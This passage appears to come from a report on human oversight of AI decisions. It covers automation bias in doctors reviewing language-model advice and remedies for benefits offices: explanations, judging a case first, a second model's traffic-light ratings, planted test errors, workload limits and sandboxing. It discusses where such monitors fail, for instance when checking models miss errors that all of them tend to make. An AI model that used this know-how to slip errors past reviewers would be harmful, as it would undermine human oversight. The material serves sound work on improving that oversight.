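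The evidence is weaker still for trainees. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warnings about lost diagnostic skill partly on opinion pieces and surveys. But the concern is reasonable, particularly under an escalation rule. If the machine settles every easy case, a new caseworker starts with the hard ones and never learns what an ordinary claim looks like. An office could deal with this by giving her some easy cases that the machine would normally settle.

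Escalation can benefit the reviewers themselves. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases a machine had passed to them than on a random selection.

### Remedies

#### Showing the machine's reasons

There is little good evidence that machine explanations help reviewers catch more errors, although designers often hope they will. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

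*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied links to medical sources, a kind of explanation that should be easier to check. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answers with these links. They judged whether the sources supported the AI's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

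The sources helped when the AI was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But in 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

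The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so some of this gap may arise because more plausible errors come with more plausible sources. The gap still suggests that reviewers do check reasons, but that the check fails when a wrong answer has a respectable-looking citation. It is better to show reviewers the original case file, because they can use it to reach their own answer instead of judging the reasons given for the machine's answer. The hotline workers had the case file, and their tool gave no reasons.

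#### Judging the case first

In Chanda's study, the doctors gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned a correct answer on 17 of those 48 occasions. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether doctors would have done worse that way.

Two experiments varied whether people saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, and found little difference. In Everett's trial, doctors improved either way. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists assessed some patients first without the AI and then with it, and there was no evidence that the order affected quality. Neither experiment was designed to test how people handle wrong advice, where the order would matter most.

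The stronger reason to have reviewers judge first is that it produces a record. If the caseworker writes down her own ruling before she sees the chatbot's, the office can count how often she was right alone and how often the chatbot changed her mind for the worse. It can then estimate h from real cases. But she has to work through each file from the start, so the draft saves her no time. Doing this for one case in ten would keep most of the information for a tenth of the extra work.

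#### A second machine's opinion

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether nudges reduce doctors' over-reliance on a language model's advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a green, amber or red light for each piece of advice. The colour came from the average rating by three language models from different families.

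The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies here, but it comes from one small trial that can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect mistakes that researchers have inserted more reliably than mistakes that all the models tend to make, and when they miss one, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

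An office with such a light could also use it as an escalation trigger, and send only amber and red cases to a reviewer.

#### Planted test cases

Planted errors test reviewers and might also improve review. They give people practice with errors that are otherwise rare, and let the office tell them right away what they missed.

Reviewers are unlikely to learn whether a machine's output is reliable just from working with it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted patients with an invented disease by how well they would supposedly respond to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. The doctors saw these results and still didn't notice that the AI's sorting was meaningless. They did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study.

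None of these experiments tested planted errors as a remedy, so the case for them rests on reasoning. Planting too many could also backfire. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. If an office plants errors in 5% of drafts and the chatbot's real error rate is 0.1%, nearly all the mistakes a caseworker sees will be planted. She may come to distrust a chatbot that is almost always right, or learn to recognise the tests. Telling her both rates would help prevent the distrust, and copying the chatbot's real past mistakes would help make the tests harder to recognise.

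#### Fewer and slower reviews

The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is the most indirect. People become less accurate as they tire, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. But none of the trials above varied reviewers' workloads and counted how many of the machine's errors they caught, so they don't give offices a tested daily caseload. An office could find its own by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

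Reducing the number of requests can be easier than finding more reviewers. Anthropic found that permission prompts fell by 84% in its own use when its coding agent ran inside a sandbox, which limits the files and websites the agent can reach. The sandbox makes most mistakes harmless, so fewer actions need a person's approval. A benefits office could do something similar by letting the chatbot's awards take effect provisionally and promising not to reclaim the money if a caseworker later reverses one.
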